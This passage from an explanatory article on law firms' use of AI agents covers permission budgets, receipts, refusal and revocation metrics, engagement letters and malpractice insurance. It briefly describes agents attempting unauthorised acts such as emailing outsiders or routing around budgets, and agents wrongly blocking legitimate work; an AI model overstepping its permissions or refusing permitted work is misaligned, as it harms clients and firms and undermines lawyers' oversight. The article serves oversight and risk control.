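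Each kind of mismatch at step 5 means something different. If the mail log shows a message with no receipt, the agent has a route around the budget. If a receipt matches nothing in the log, either the receipt is false or the log is incomplete. If the log and the receipt agree but nobody approved the message, the approval step failed. Agreement between the records is weak evidence when the same software produces both, because one fault could affect both.

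### Three measures

Tsipursky recommends measuring time saved, accuracy, unauthorised actions refused and revocation speed together. He doesn't define these measures, and careless definitions of the last two could make a bad system look safe.

The refusal rate is R = Uᵣ / U, where U is the number of unauthorised acts that agents attempt and Uᵣ is the number that the systems refuse. In live work nobody knows U, because some successful attempts go unnoticed, so the firm should measure R by planting attempts in a test matter. If the systems refuse 57 of 60 planted attempts, R is 95%. The firm still has to examine the three that succeeded, since emailing a stranger is far worse than saving a draft in the wrong folder.

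Time to revoke is the time from the withdrawal of permission to the last moment any system accepts the old authority. Suppose the document store stops accepting it after four seconds and the mail server after nine, but the data room checks only the expiry time and continues to accept it for 11 minutes. The time to revoke is then 11 minutes. Reporting the average, under four minutes, would understate how long the old authority still worked in the data room.

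The third measure, which isn't on Tsipursky's list, is the share of legitimate requests that the systems block. If an agent makes 1,500 legitimate requests and the systems refuse 30, the rate is 2%. Firms need this figure because software that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate. A lawyer has to read at least a sample of the refusals to decide which requests were legitimate.

### What engagement letters ask

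Some of the newest terms in engagement letters cover the client's use of AI rather than the firm's. *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work* (Robert, 2026) reports that clients increasingly consult AI before they start working with a lawyer. Some lawyers now charge for dealing with the output, according to LawFuel's *The AI-Armed Client Sees Lawyers Rewriting Their Fee Agreements* (2026).

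The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 523, released on 20 May, allows lawyers to include client duties in engagement letters, such as not recording conversations with the lawyer. Two Boston lawyers said in *ABA opinion addresses client rules in engagement letters* (Olson, 2026) that they would have expected more on clients' use of AI, which can put privilege at risk.

Corporate clients are also getting advice to limit how their law firms use AI. Raconteur's guide for in-house legal teams recommends that engagement letters require firms to disclose their AI tools, keep an audit trail that names reviewers, and reserve certain work for humans. The guide relies on an executive at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI. He suggests that a client might let AI draft a memo for human review but not let an agent file a motion. That distinction is already part of an authority budget. However,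 Conventus Law finds that most clients' guidelines for outside lawyers predate AI, and that a clause such as "use AI responsibly" is too vague to govern risk.

The closest official model is a sample policy from the Illinois ARDC, the commission that regulates the state's lawyers. It requires the responsible attorney to check for restrictions on a client or project before anyone uses an approved generative AI tool on it. Clients can impose restrictions in the engagement letter or opt out. A lawyer therefore decides whether the tool may be used on each matter, and an authority budget would also specify what the agent may do once the lawyer has agreed.

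Alder's letter needs only a few sentences. It should say that the firm will use AI agents to read Cedar's documents and prepare drafts, that the agents will send nothing outside the firm without a lawyer's approval, and that their access will end with the review. It should also name the partner who answers for the agents and let Alder ask for the receipts. The firm should put matching limits in its contract with the software vendor. Mondaq's *Contracting For Agentic AI Solutions* recommends that such contracts list what the agents may do, what they may not do, and what they must refer to a human.

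### What malpractice insurers ask

*AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds* (Snape, 2026) reported in June that seven of 13 insurers of American lawyers had seen more AI-related claims over the past year. Together the 13 cover more than 80% of the 200 firms in a leading ranking of large US practices, according to *AI claims reach legal malpractice market* (Bolivar). But in August, insurance professionals who sell in Maryland reported no wave of claims, according to The Daily Record's *AI hasn’t triggered flood of legal malpractice claims, but insurers watching* (2026). Both accounts could be right, because claims can rise from almost none and still be rare.

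Insurers differ in what they ask law firms about AI. The EPIC survey's organiser found that many already ask extra questions. But the insurer Berkley Select told The Daily Record that it did not, while another insurer, ALPS, expected to ask for more detail. In England, a firm owner told the Law Gazette that this year's renewal form included questions about policies, risk plans and what staff were doing with AI. A broker there said insurers were interested in accuracy, data security and precautions, and thought they were still gathering facts.

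These questions concern the whole firm, and none of the insurers mentioned asking for a budget for each engagement. The Daily Record's *5 ways malpractice insurers say law firms can reduce AI risk* (2026) reports the more basic advice to adopt a written policy listing approved tools, permitted uses and review procedures. Budgets and receipts would help a firm show that its policy works in practice. They would also settle who manages AI. In a poll at a Law Society conference, almost half of those voting said that managing AI was up to individual fee-earners, and only 24% chose the supervising or managing partner.

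Exclusions for AI seem uncommon in lawyers' policies so far. A broker who specialises in these policies knew of one insurer with such a clause in August. Lockton's *Spotlight* notes that Hamilton Insurance Group has a generative AI exclusion that could limit professional liability cover. ACEDS's *Agentic AI Liability* claims that some malpractice insurers exclude or limit more autonomous uses, but it names none, and its author works for a legal services company. Exclusions are also easy to miss, because insurers can narrow cover through definitions and application questions, as Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* warns. A firm that tells its insurer that a lawyer approves every outgoing message should make sure this is true.

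Even full malpractice cover typically excludes court sanctions, disciplinary penalties and fines. Some other losses may be covered by neither malpractice nor cyber insurance. If Alder's agent uses a valid credential to email the memo to the wrong person, a cyber insurer might dispute whether its policy applies, because nobody has broken in. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that cyber insurers are already rethinking their wording. Specialists quoted in *AI sharpens attacks on law firms* (Snape, 2026) warned of uncertain coverage and small sublimits, which cap the payment for one kind of loss. Before connecting an agent to email, the firm should ask both its malpractice and cyber insurers whether they would cover a misdirected memo.

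### Cost, convenience and unapproved tools

Writing a budget takes a larger share of the fee on small matters. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends 45 minutes writing one, it costs $225. That hardly matters on a company purchase, but it is 15% of a $1,500 fee for a tenancy dispute, and either the client or the firm has to pay for it. A template that takes five minutes to adapt reduces the cost to $25.

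Receipts are harder for a small firm, which can't build them and must rely on its vendors. The cheapest option is to let the agent read and draft without connecting it to email, court filing or payments. A lawyer then sends everything by hand, and the document system's ordinary log covers most of what a receipt would record. This is slower, but a sole practitioner with a few dozen clients probably loses little. Larger firms that want agents to send and file should pay for full receipts.

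Convenience is a harder problem, because a budget limits nothing if a busy partner makes it wide enough to avoid interruptions. Partners may also widen a budget to solve one problem and forget to narrow it again, a habit that Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the technology company SHI, describes in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* (2026). A firm can set each extension to expire, perhaps the next evening, so that the original budget returns. Someone outside the deal team should also check the receipts for permissions the agent never used.

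A budget can also be too narrow. Eloise Butterworth of the consultancy HiveRisk told the Law Society conference that insurers will probably worry more about firms that claim to have banned AI, because their staff use it anyway without safeguards. An associate whose agent refuses to open a contract at 11 p.m. can paste it into a free chatbot, where no ethical wall applies and the firm gets no receipt. Firms should therefore treat a high rate of wrongly blocked work as a security problem, and have somebody on call who can correct a budget within minutes.
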